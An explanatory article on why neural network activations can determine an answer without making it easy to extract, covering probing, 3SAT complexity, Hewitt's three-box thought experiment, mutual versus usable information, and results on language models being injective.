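# Hard-to-compute structure in neural representations: why a representation can contain an answer without making it easy to extract

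## What does it mean for a network's activations to contain an answer?

As a neural network turns an input into an output, it produces lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can record. Activations often determine the answer to some question about the input, such as whether a word is a noun or how to solve a logic puzzle. But they can leave only one answer possible and still leave nearly all the work of finding it to whoever reads them. The study of this hard-to-compute structure draws on interpretability research, which examines the insides of trained networks, and computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation is needed to solve them. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, the computer scientist John Hewitt brought the two fields together with a thought experiment about three boxes that receive logic puzzles called 3SAT problems.

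### Layers, activations and probes

Most networks consist of layers. The simplest kind of layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of learned weights, adds a learned list of numbers, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as input. A language model's layers are more elaborate, but they also produce a list of activations for each word or word fragment. A representation is the whole list of activations that a layer produces for an input. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) explains that single entries in the list ("neurons") are poor units of study because networks spread one feature over many neurons and one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts.

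People can't tell whether several thousand activations separate nouns from verbs just by looking at them, so researchers usually train a probe, or decoder, which is a separate model that predicts a property of the input from the representation alone. The researcher has to choose the property beforehand. For this reason, Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the method as useful mainly where people already have expectations about which properties matter.

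To test whether activations contain parts of speech, a researcher might run ten thousand sentences through a language model whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations at one layer for every word. A person labels each word with its part of speech. In "The cat meows for dinner", an example from Davies and Khakzar, the labels are determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. The researcher uses most of this data to train the probe. The probe guesses a label from each recorded representation, and a training algorithm compares the guess with the correct label and adjusts the probe's own weights to reduce the error. The researcher then tests the probe on the held-out data, which was not used in training. A good score on the training data alone would mean little, because a flexible enough probe can memorise its training pairs one by one.

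Before training, the researcher also chooses a probe family, which is the set of functions the probe can be selected from. The most common family is linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. If the property has many possible values, the probe computes one total per value and picks the value with the largest total. A more permissive family is small neural networks, usually multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have at least one nonlinear layer before the final sum and so can combine activations with one another before weighting them.

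Two activations can completely determine a property that a linear probe cannot extract. Suppose each activation is 0 or 1, and the property holds when exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum, cannot get all four cases right, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) lie at opposite corners of a square and no straight line separates them from the other two corners. An MLP with two hidden units can, by computing r(a + b) − 2r(a + b − 1), where a and b are the activations and r(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. This expression equals 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise.

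Researchers disagree about which family of probes to allow. A classifier has to make its classes linearly separable by its last layer, which supports using linear probes there. A simple probe is also less able to solve the task itself. But Davies and Khakzar point out that networks are nonlinear by design, and that earlier layers need not represent a property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

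### 3SAT: easy to check, apparently hard to solve

A decoder needs only one extra layer to extract the one-or-the-other property. Other properties may require much more computation, and 3SAT is a standard place to look for them. A 3SAT problem has variables, each of which is either 1 (true) or 0 (false), and a list of clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. A clause is true when at least one of its literals is true. The task is to find an assignment, meaning a value for each variable, that makes every clause true.

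With three variables, x₁, x₂ and x₃, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments. A clause that mentions all three variables is false only when all three of its literals are false, and exactly one assignment brings that about. So each such clause rules out one assignment of the eight, and seven different clauses leave a single solution:

| Clause | Assignment it rules out (x₁, x₂, x₃) |
|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ or x₃ | 0, 0, 0 |
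| x₁ or x₂ or not-x₃ | 0, 0, 1 |
| x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃ | 0, 1, 0 |
| x₁ or not-x₂ or not-x₃ | 0, 1, 1 |
| not-x₁ or x₂ or x₃ | 1, 0, 0 |
| not-x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃ | 1, 1, 0 |
| not-x₁ or not-x₂ or not-x₃ | 1, 1, 1 |

The solution is 1, 0, 1, the only assignment missing from the right-hand column. No single clause gives this solution, but together the clauses rule out every other assignment.

Anyone can solve this example by crossing off rows. With 300 variables, the same method would have to go through 2³⁰⁰ assignments, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A machine that tested a billion billion assignments per second would need about 2 × 10⁷² seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Each clause still mentions just three variables, so it rules out one eighth of all assignments, but the eighths overlap in complicated ways, and the clauses don't provide a short list of the assignments that remain.

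Complexity theorists describe this by how the number of steps a method takes grows with the size of the problem, n. The growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential if it is like 2ⁿ, or another number above 1 raised to a multiple of n. At n = 10, n³ is 1,000 and 2ⁿ is 1,024. At n = 300, n³ is 27 million, while 2ⁿ has 91 digits. Some methods are faster than trying everything. One randomised search takes on the order of (4/3)ⁿ steps, but for 300 variables that is still about 3 × 10³⁷.

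A proposed solution is quick to check. Given the values of all 300 variables, one looks for a true literal in each clause, which takes at most 3,600 look-ups for a formula with 1,200 clauses. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. For 3SAT, the question is whether a solution exists, and a solution is the proof. Nobody knows of a kind of proof for "no" answers that is comparably short for every formula without a solution. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. 3SAT is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. One could also use such an algorithm to find a solution, by fixing the variables one at a time and checking after each step whether a solution remains.

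Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT, and most specialists expect that none exists. This conjecture is known as P ≠ NP, and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in it at 96 per cent. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger conjecture, which holds that the worst-case running time of 3SAT is truly exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that would refute it. Aaronson already writes of a refutation, while Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* is more reserved and describes an independent examination under way in November. Even if the results hold, they leave P versus NP open, because a running time such as 2 raised to the square root of n grows more slowly than every exponential but faster than every polynomial. A better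 bound of this kind also doesn't by itself make large formulas practical to solve.

The conjecture concerns worst cases. It requires only that every fast method fail on some formulas, and many formulas are easy. If a 300-variable formula contains no negations, setting every variable to 1 solves it. Engineers checking chip designs routinely run programs called SAT solvers on far larger formulas, often successfully. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks whether a round trip through a set of places fits within a given length, is also NP-complete, yet researchers have solved a very large instance of it. According to Eurasia Review, Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, and in May 2004 the researchers finished proving that no shorter tour existed, after a computation equivalent to about 85 years on a single machine. A problem can therefore be NP-complete even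 though particular formulas, or whole collections of them, are easy. An argument that a representation is hard to decode has to assume that the formulas involved are hard.

### Mutual information

The idea that the clauses "leave no alternative" has an exact counterpart in information theory. The entropy of a random quantity Y measures uncertainty about it in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible values y and p(y) is the probability of each. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once one has learned X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

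I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Suppose someone picks one of the eight assignments, Y, uniformly at random and writes down the seven clauses that leave it as the only solution. An observer starts with H(Y) = 3 bits of uncertainty. Learning only the value of x₁ leaves four equally likely assignments, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so x₁ and Y have 1 bit of mutual information. Seeing the seven clauses instead leaves no uncertainty, so the clauses and Y have 3 bits of mutual information.

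Suppose each formula in a set has 300 true-or-false variables and exactly one solution, and every assignment is equally likely to be that solution. The formula and its solution share 300 bits of mutual information, the most possible, but an observer who receives the formula may have no practical way of finding the solution. Mutual information doesn't account for this difficulty. It describes an observer with unlimited computing power, who learns as much about the solution from the formula as from seeing the solution written out. Usable information, a later measure, restricts the observer to a chosen set of predictors.

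### Four claims about one representation

When people say that a network's activations "contain" an answer, they may mean any of the following:

1. The activations determine the answer.
2. A cheap decoder can read the answer from the activations.
3. The network computed the answer.
4. The network uses the answer.

A network's activations can determine an answer that is hard to extract from them. If a network receives 300-variable formulas with one solution each, and its first layer only copies the formula into the activations, then the activations determine the solution because the formula does. The same holds for any layer from which one could in principle reconstruct the input. Since this follows logically from each formula having only one solution, a probe's failure to find the solution does not refute it.

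It is a stricter requirement that a decoder be able to extract the answer with little computation. If 300 of the activations hold the solution's values in order, a linear probe can read off each value directly, but if the activations only hold the copied formula, the decoder still has to solve it. This requirement needs a stated limit on computation, which the choice of probe family partly sets in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between a property that is "computable from" a representation and one that is "encoded in" it, since a powerful probe may itself be computing the property.

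A linear probe may easily read an answer from a layer even if the network didn't compute it. If the input already included the solution to the formula, for example, the layers would only need to pass it along for the probe to score perfectly. To show that the network computed the answer between the input and that layer, we need to compare what the probe can read from the layer with what the same probe could read from the input.

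A network uses a property when its later computation depends on the part of the representation that encodes the property. For example, a network could work out the solution by its tenth layer but output only the number of clauses in the formula, in which case overwriting the solution would not affect any later computation. A network can also use an appended solution that it never computed.

Writers on probing do not always distinguish these claims. Davies and Khakzar describe a strong assumption behind much of the work, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. Hewitt deliberately sets aside whether the network uses the property. People adapt one network to many tasks and may never look at its original output, so he thinks it is worth knowing that a property is easy to extract from a middle layer even if the network's own predictions don't depend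 on it. Barez and colleagues accept probes as evidence that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

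## What do the three 3SAT boxes show?

Each box in the thought experiment takes a hard 3SAT formula with n variables and prints an output. A box always prints the same output for the same formula.

The gold box prints n zeros and ones, one for each variable. These values are a solution if the formula has one. Otherwise, the box still prints an assignment, which makes at least one clause false. Hewitt calls this box an oracle, meaning he assumes it can solve 3SAT in polynomial time and doesn't explain how.

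The unk box prints n words, each "blep" or "fren". Its builder secretly flipped a fair coin once to decide what the words mean. If the coin landed heads, "blep" means 1 and "fren" means 0, and if it landed tails, the reverse. Otherwise the unk box solves problems just as the gold box does.

The id box prints a whole number, a different one for each formula. The numbers have no further structure.

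### How much work is left

The seven-clause formula with three variables, whose only solution is 1, 0, 1, gives these outputs:

| Box | Output | Work left to find the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1 0 1 | None |
| Unk | "blep fren blep" (heads) or "fren blep fren" (tails) | At most two checks |
| Id | An arbitrary number, such as 7306 | Recover the formula and search, or consult a complete table |

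Someone who sees "blep fren blep" and doesn't know how the coin landed has two candidates, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 0. The second makes the clause "x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃" false, so the first is the solution. There are two candidates however many variables the formula has. With 300 variables and 1,200 clauses, checking both takes at most 7,200 look-ups, while an exhaustive search would have to cover 2³⁰⁰ assignments.

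The checks also show how the coin landed, unless both candidates happen to be solutions. After that, anyone can translate the box's later outputs word by word. Hewitt imagines a scientist who works out this translation by watching the box, and he treats the translation as a probe. A linear probe is enough because, if we write "blep" as 1 and "fren" as 0, each variable's value is either its word's number or 1 minus that number.

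The code would be harder to guess if the builder had flipped a separate coin for each variable. With 300 variables there would be 2³⁰⁰ possible codes, and trying them one by one would be no better than searching for the solution directly. But a scientist could still learn the code from a single well-chosen formula. The scientist could combine 100 copies of the seven-clause formula, each with its own three variables, into one formula with 300 variables and 700 clauses. Its only solution is 1, 0, 1 repeated 100 times, so the box's output would show what "blep" means at every position.

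If the builder had instead used new coin flips for every formula, the words would carry no information about the solution, and studying earlier outputs wouldn't help. The unk box is useful because its code stays the same across formulas. A probe relies on the same kind of stability to generalize from its training data to new inputs.

A scientist given only the number 7306 has nothing to check and would have to find out which formula it stands for, then solve that formula. The alternative is a table that lists a solution next to every number. This is manageable for three variables, because there are eight possible clauses that mention all three, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of clauses. For 300 variables and 1,200 clauses, the number of possible formulas has nearly 5,900 digits, and someone would have to solve every formula to fill in the table.

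### Knowledge as making prediction easier

Hewitt thinks the gold box clearly has knowledge of satisfiability, the property of having at least one solution. He thinks the unk box is not very different, since its knowledge is only a little harder to extract, and that the id box has none, because having the box brings nobody closer to an answer. His summary, which he admits is imperfect, is that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict".

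For a neural network, "easier" means easier than predicting the property from the network's input. So a layer that only copies a formula or a solution from the input adds no knowledge in this sense.

Hewitt argues that trained networks often resemble the unk box. Nobody tells a language model how to write down parts of speech, but its layers may do most of the work of identifying them and leave the results in a code that a probe can learn. (NeuroSAT, a network trained on satisfiability problems, is a real case that comes close to an unk box.)

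This notion of knowledge requires much less than the everyday one. Hewitt allows that the unk box may not know, in a philosophical sense, what a satisfiability problem is, and says one could equally credit a book with knowledge. A printed list of 3SAT problems and their solutions would qualify, because looking up a solution is easier than solving the problem. Readers who reserve "know" for minds can substitute "makes easier to predict" without changing anything a probe could measure.

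A more serious worry is that knowledge in this sense seems to depend on the people looking for it, so that a network would know more whenever researchers invented a better probe. Hewitt offers two replies. One is to accept this, because the account was always about what we can access. The other is that the better method existed before anyone thought of it, so the knowledge was extractable all along. On this view, each working decoder proves a lower bound on what the network knows, and a later decoder can only raise the bound.

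The second reply holds for how easily a property can be extracted from a representation. A successful decoder shows that extraction is at least that easy, and no later discovery can undo this. But the account compares how easy the property is to predict with the system and without it, so discovering a better decoder for the input can lower the estimate of what the system adds. If someone found a fast algorithm for 3SAT, anyone could solve the formulas directly, and the gold box would save them much less work, even though its output would be the same.

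This problem especially affects the 3SAT example. If undiscovered methods count, so does a fast 3SAT algorithm, if one exists. The claim that the gold box turns a problem with no polynomial-time solution into one that has one therefore depends on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP. By contrast, anyone can test the decoder behind the claim that the unk box's output is easy to translate.

### Finding a solution and knowing whether one exists

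The thought experiment involves two separate tasks, finding a solution to the formula and deciding whether it has one. The gold and unk boxes always print an assignment, so their output alone doesn't show whether the formula has a solution.

Suppose we add an eighth clause, "not-x₁ or x₂ or not-x₃", to the seven-clause formula. This clause rules out 1, 0, 1, the only assignment left, so the new formula has no solution. The gold box has to print something, and it may well print 1 0 1 again. Someone who sees only "1 0 1" can't tell which of the two formulas went in.

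Someone who also has the formula can tell them apart by checking the assignment against the clauses. The gold box prints a solution whenever one exists, so a single failed check shows that the formula has none. With the unk box, both readings must fail to show this, unless the person already knows how the coin landed.

This affects an argument that Hewitt makes against using mutual information to interpret probes. He writes X for the formula, Y for its satisfiability and φ(X) for the unk box's output, and claims that

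I(φ(X); Y) = I(X; Y).

If this were right, the box's output and the original formula would have the same mutual information with satisfiability, even though the output leaves far less work to do. Mutual information would then not measure the work the box saves, which is its whole contribution.

The equation doesn't hold in general. Suppose the seven-clause and eight-clause formulas are equally likely, and the unk box prints "blep fren blep" for both. Satisfiability then has 1 bit of entropy. The formula determines whether it is satisfiable, so I(X; Y) = 1 bit. The box's output is the same for both formulas, so I(φ(X); Y) = 0.

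The data processing inequality, a standard result that Hewitt cites, guarantees only that the left side is no greater than the right. Computing something from X cannot produce more information about Y than X already contains. The two sides are certain to be equal if X can be reconstructed from the result, but the unk box rules this out by mapping the 256 three-variable formulas onto only eight possible outputs. The two sides could still happen to be equal, for example if the box printed certain assignments only for formulas without solutions, but nothing in its description ensures this.

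The id box does satisfy the equation. It gives each formula its own number, so the number determines the formula and therefore its satisfiability. Mutual information is thus as high for this useless box as for the formula itself, while in the example above it is zero for the useful box. The error in the example therefore doesn't undermine Hewitt's criticism, which the id box supports better than the unk box does.

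There are also two ways to repair the unk box example. The first is to change the property from satisfiability to the assignment that the gold box would print. The formula determines this assignment, because the gold box always responds to a formula in the same way. The unk box's output determines it too, since for any particular box the coin has already landed. If all eight assignments of three variables are equally likely, the formula and the output each share 3 bits of mutual information with the assignment, but only the output makes it easy to find. (When a formula has several solutions, one would also need to know how the gold box chooses between them. Formulas with one solution avoid this complication.)

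The coin matters if we average over many unk boxes, half built after heads and half after tails. In that case, a single "blep" gives no information about its variable. This is why Hewitt says that words and values would be uncorrelated across such a sample. But the whole output still narrows the eight possible assignments to two, so it carries 2 bits. For example, if the first two words match, the first two variables have the same value.

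The second repair keeps satisfiability as the property but gives the decoder both the formula and the box's output. The output adds no information about satisfiability, because the formula already determines the answer, but it reduces the decoder's work from a search to one or two checks. Conditional probing, which the post later introduces, likewise gives a probe both the representation and a baseline.

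Satisfiability is harder to decode from the id box's number than from the formula, whereas Hewitt says only that it is no easier. Someone who has only the number must recover the formula before they can start searching for a satisfying assignment. This might be quick if the numbers followed a simple rule, but they are arbitrary, so it takes a record of which number went to which formula. A decoder that receives both can ignore the number and do as well as it would with the formula alone.

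### Aaronson's two primes

The idea behind the boxes is much older than Hewitt's post. In 1950 Alan Turing criticised the assumption that a mind knows all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Aaronson (2011) uses Turing's remark as an epigraph in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, then asks what it means to call a prime number "known".

The largest known prime at the time was p = 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Most people would say that p is known but that p′, defined as the first prime larger than p, isn't. Yet each definition picks out exactly one number, and both numbers are certain to be prime, p because somebody has proved it and p′ by definition. One can even write a program that is certain to find p′, since there is always a prime between N and 2N for any N above 1, which limits how far the program has to search. If knowing a prime only took a definition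 that picks out one number and a guarantee that the number is prime, anyone could beat the record by defining p′.

Aaronson suggests that the difference is computational. Given k, an algorithm can write out the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. Nobody knows a comparably efficient algorithm that provably finds the next prime. The obvious method is to test one number after another, but nobody has proved that the next prime comes soon enough for this to be quick.

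Hewitt opens his post with the two primes and compares them with even numbers. If z is a known even number, "the next even number after z" seems just as well known, because one only has to add 2. The difference lies in how much work the reader must do to find the number, not in the words "the next".

The moving-target problem also arises for primes. Under Cramér's Conjecture, the gap between neighbouring primes with n digits is never more than roughly n². Aaronson points out that if mathematicians proved this, "the first prime larger than 2ᵏ − 1" would start to count as a known prime by his criterion, because the search would provably be short, even though the description and the number would stay the same. He accepts this consequence, and his position resembles the first of the two replies about probes, in which knowledge depends on our methods.

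A second example in the essay helps with the id box. Aaronson supposes that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one decides that the other is conscious. A table could list every possible conversation of that length and the reply a particular person would give next. The table would be far too large to fit in the observed universe but still finite, so a computer program that imitates the person exists in principle. He concludes that the serious question is how much time and memory such a program needs and how long it must be. The same goes for a table that turns id numbers into solutions. Its mathematical existence confirms that the numbers determine the solutions, but not that anyone could use the numbers to find them.

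### Kirsh on explicit information

In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh describes computation as a process that makes implicit information explicit. The expression ∛125 determines the number 5, but it isn't explicitly about 5, and a reader has to calculate to get from one to the other. The amount of calculation depends on the reader, since someone who has memorised the first ten cubes can recall the answer at once.

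According to the philosopher Pierre Steiner's critical discussion in *Mental Explicitness* (2005), Kirsh's account starts from what makes printed words explicit. They have a definite location, they keep their meaning when moved, that meaning is definite, and people who know the language grasp it directly. Kirsh then replaces these properties with conditions on processing. A reader must be able to separate the symbols easily, identify each one trivially and read it in constant time, regardless of the size of the problem.

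Each digit from the gold box passes this test, and so does each word from the unk box once the reader knows the code. The test has to apply to one symbol at a time because reading 300 values takes longer than reading three. If it applied to whole messages, it would exclude most ordinary sentences, because longer sentences take longer to understand.

Andy Clark built on this account in *The Presence of a Symbol* (1992), which argues that one can't separate an inner code from the processes that operate on it. In Clark's version, as Steiner presents it, information is more explicit when a system can use it more easily and in more ways. A code that only one specialised process could read would then be less explicit than one that many processes could read.

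Steiner objects that both versions confuse what a representation is like with what its user can do. Some parts of the mind may hold information in a distinct physical form that most other parts can't access, and he thinks it odd to call this information inexplicit. He also distinguishes information a system could access from information it is accessing now. He proposes that a system represents content explicitly when it contains a distinct physical structure whose function is to carry that content.

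The two sides would disagree about the unk box. Each of its words stands for one variable's value. If carrying that value is the word's function, "blep" is as explicit as "1", even if nobody knows the code. On the processing view, "blep" becomes explicit for a reader only when that reader learns what it means. Hewitt's account is closer to the processing view, which suits probing better because researchers can measure how well a given decoder extracts something. To apply Steiner's definition, they would first have to establish an activation pattern's function, and decoding the pattern doesn't tell them that.

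### Object identity in the retina

The neuroscientists James DiCarlo and David Cox applied similar reasoning to vision in 2007. When someone looks at a face, the pattern of light on the retina may be enough to determine whose face it is, since everything the brain learns from looking comes through the eyes. But the person's identity is hard to extract from the retina's responses. *Searching for visual features that explain response variance of face neurons* explains that variations in one object, such as a change of position, typically alter the retinal image more than replacing it with another object of the same category. Two photographs of the same person from different angles can therefore differ more, point by point, than photographs of two people from the same angle.

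We can picture the retina's response to an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each cell. As a face turns or moves, the point traces out a curved surface. A second face has its own surface, and the two may wind around each other so that no flat boundary separates them. Neuroscientists call such surfaces tangled. The one-or-the-other property of two activations is a small example of the same problem.

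Later stages of the visual system seem to reduce the tangling. *Searching for visual features that explain response variance of face neurons* describes recordings by Hung and colleagues from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a region involved in recognising objects. The neurons' responses to different objects were well separated across various sizes and positions. *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling* reports DiCarlo and colleagues' hypothesis that, at each stage, local groups of neurons make their output a little less tangled than their input.

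HMAX, a model of object recognition, shows how such a stage could work. It alternates between simple cells and complex cells. Simple cells respond to particular combinations of features, roughly like an "and". Complex cells respond if any of several simple cells is active, roughly like an "or", for instance by taking the largest of their responses. If those simple cells detect the same pattern in different places, the complex cell's response stays the same when the object moves slightly.

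As with the gold and unk boxes, the visual system does work on an input that makes an answer easier to extract, but the amount of work is very different. A linear decoder fails on tangled representations, but a few stages of simple nonlinear processing may be enough to untangle them, and people recognise most objects almost immediately. No known polynomial-time decoder works on hard 3SAT formulas. So when researchers call something "easy" to extract, they may mean that a weighted sum is enough, that a reader needs only constant time for each symbol, or that some polynomial-time algorithm exists. A property can be hard by the first standard and easy by the last.

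## How can ease of extraction be measured?

Mutual information can't measure how easy a property is to extract, because no amount of processing can increase it. Write X for a network's input, Y for the property and φ(X) for the representation that the network computes from X. Anyone who has X can compute φ(X), so X supports every prediction that φ(X) supports. In symbols:

H(Y | X) = H(Y | X, φ(X)) ≤ H(Y | φ(X)).

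The equality holds because φ(X) adds nothing once we have X. The inequality holds because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average. Subtracting both ends from H(Y) gives the data processing inequality:

I(φ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

As with the id box, the two sides are equal if φ is injective, meaning that it never gives two different inputs the same output. So by this measure, even a network that does much useful work can't produce an output that scores higher than its input.

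### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, nevertheless argued that probing should estimate the mutual information between a representation R and a property Y. A probe assigns a probability to each possible label. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, and this average can't be lower than H(Y | R). Therefore

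I(R; Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy of the probe.

A better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, which goes against the usual preference for simple probes. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a probe reads the property directly from the representation or learns to compute it.

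They also prove a theorem that seems to make the exercise pointless. They assume that BERT, a language model from 2018, never gives two words in context the same representation. This makes BERT injective, so a sentence's representations have exactly as much mutual information with any property as the sentence itself does. A perfect probe would therefore measure only facts about language, such as how much context helps to identify parts of speech, and not anything about BERT.

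Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's representations must have at least as much mutual information with parts of speech, because one could in principle work out the word from BERT's representation and then look up its fastText vector. But their estimates were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the best probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. For dependency labels, which name a word's grammatical relation to another word, the estimates were higher for BERT in every language, by at most 0.55 bits. They attributed the negative results to limited training data, which had left the probes unable to extract all the information in the representations. They recommended that later work define ease of extraction rigorously, but did not attempt it themselves.

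Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem but argue that probing shouldn't aim to estimate mutual information, because it doesn't distinguish usable information from unusable information. An encrypted document and its decrypted text have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but only the decrypted text is useful to a reader without the key. Hewitt also objects that, in practice, estimating the mutual information between hard 3SAT formulas and their satisfiability would require solving the formulas.

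### Activations that identify the prompt

In 2020, the uniqueness of BERT's representations was only an assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a similar claim about decoder-only transformers, the kind of network behind most current chatbots. These models split a prompt into tokens (words or word fragments) and compute activations for each token from that token and the ones before it. The theorem concerns the final activations at the last token, which the model uses to predict what comes next. If the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, and training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1, then with probability one no two different prompts produce the same last-token activations.

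The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic because the model's components are, which means roughly that a power series describes it near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has no chance of hitting. The researchers construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, so the distance isn't zero everywhere, and random initial weights separate them with probability one. This remains true after training, because a step of gradient descent can't map a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero. Since the context window allows only finitely many prompts, the result holds for every pair of prompts at once.

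Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions, meaning pairs of prompts with the same activations. They ran 100,000 prompts from four datasets through six language models and compared about 5 billion pairs per model. They counted a pair as a collision if its activations were less than 0.000001 apart, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. In a second test, they appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions.

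The theorem assumes that activations have unlimited precision, but computers round them. Suppose a model has 4,096 activations at each position and stores each in 16 bits. The activations at the last token can then take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ combinations of values. With a vocabulary of 128,255 tokens, there are about 2⁶⁷⁸⁷⁵ prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of them must share the same activations. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and the tests suggest that collisions between prompts people would write are very unlikely. Nikolaou and colleagues list rounding among the exceptions to their proof, though they found no collisions in models whose weights they had rounded to 4 or 8 bits. It is also possible to create a collision deliberately by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

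Even when activations identify a prompt, recovering it may be hard. The same researchers wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from one layer's activations at every position. It tries candidates for the first token until the activations match, then does the same for each later token. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 320,000 trials, whereas there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. According to the theorem, the last token's activations alone also determine the prompt, but the researchers leave an efficient way of recovering it from them to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same distinction between determining an input and recovering it, calling a model invertible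 only if someone can find the inverting function in practice.

If the theorem holds for the models people use, their activations determine whatever the prompt determines, including the solution of a 3SAT formula that has only one. Nikolaou and colleagues infer that missing information can't be the reason a probe fails, and they regard this as a sound foundation for probing. But the theorem also applies to a network's random initial weights, so containing the information isn't evidence that the network has learned anything, and mutual information can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

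### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, solved this problem by restricting the predictions that count. They begin with a predictive family V, a set of functions that each take a value x and return a probability for every possible value of Y. In probing, V is the probe family. A prediction costs −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct value, which is 0 bits for a correct prediction made with certainty, 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 2 bits for 1/4. The V-entropy is the lowest average cost that predictors in V can achieve:

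Hᵥ(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)], over all f in V.

The infimum, "inf", is the greatest lower bound. It allows for cases in which predictors come closer and closer to a value without reaching it. Hᵥ(Y) is the corresponding cost when the predictor doesn't receive X. The V-information, or usable information, is the saving:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X).

If V contains all functions, the best predictor gives the true probability of each value, and V-information is the same as mutual information.

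The family must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. For any set of probabilities that a predictor in V can produce, V must contain a predictor that produces them whatever x is. A linear probe can do this by setting its weights to zero and keeping only a constant. Without the condition, receiving X could make the best available prediction worse, and the information could be negative. Hewitt and colleagues give an example that fails the condition, a multilayer perceptron whose first layer has fixed random weights. That layer mixes its inputs, so the later layers can't use one input while ignoring another.

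Exclusive or (XOR) shows how much the choice of V matters. Let a and b be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Y has 1 bit of entropy and the pair (a, b) determines it, so the mutual information between Y and the pair is 1 bit.

Now let V be the linear probes. Each computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) to Y = 1. The cost is log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ) when Y is 1 and log₂(1 + eˢ) when Y is 0. In all four cases we can write it as log₂(1 + eᶻ), with these values of z:

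| a, b | Y | z |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | c |
| 0, 1 | 1 | −w₂ − c |
| 1, 0 | 1 | −w₁ − c |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c |

The four values of z add up to zero whatever the weights are. The graph of log₂(1 + eᶻ) curves upwards, so the average of the four losses is at least the loss at the average z, which is log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit. A probe that ignores a and b and always assigns a probability of 1/2 also has an average loss of 1 bit. The linear usable information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0.

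Suppose a network adds the product ab to the representation. Since Y = a + b − 2ab, a linear probe can then use the score k(a + b − 2ab − 1/2), which is k/2 when Y is 1 and −k/2 when Y is 0. The log loss on every prediction is log₂(1 + e^(−k/2)) bits, which is about 0.01 bits at k = 10 and approaches zero as k grows. No finite weights make the loss zero, but its infimum is zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because a and b already determine ab.

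The data processing inequality therefore fails for usable information, as Xu and colleagues intended. A network can create usable information by computing something that the predictors in V can't. Unlike mutual information, usable information also depends on direction. A one-way function h is easy to compute but hard to reverse, so if V contains only fast algorithms, X provides much more usable information about h(X) than h(X) does about X.

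Usable information is easier to estimate from data than mutual information, which is hard to estimate when there are many variables. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. The bound is looser for richer families of predictors, which can overfit.

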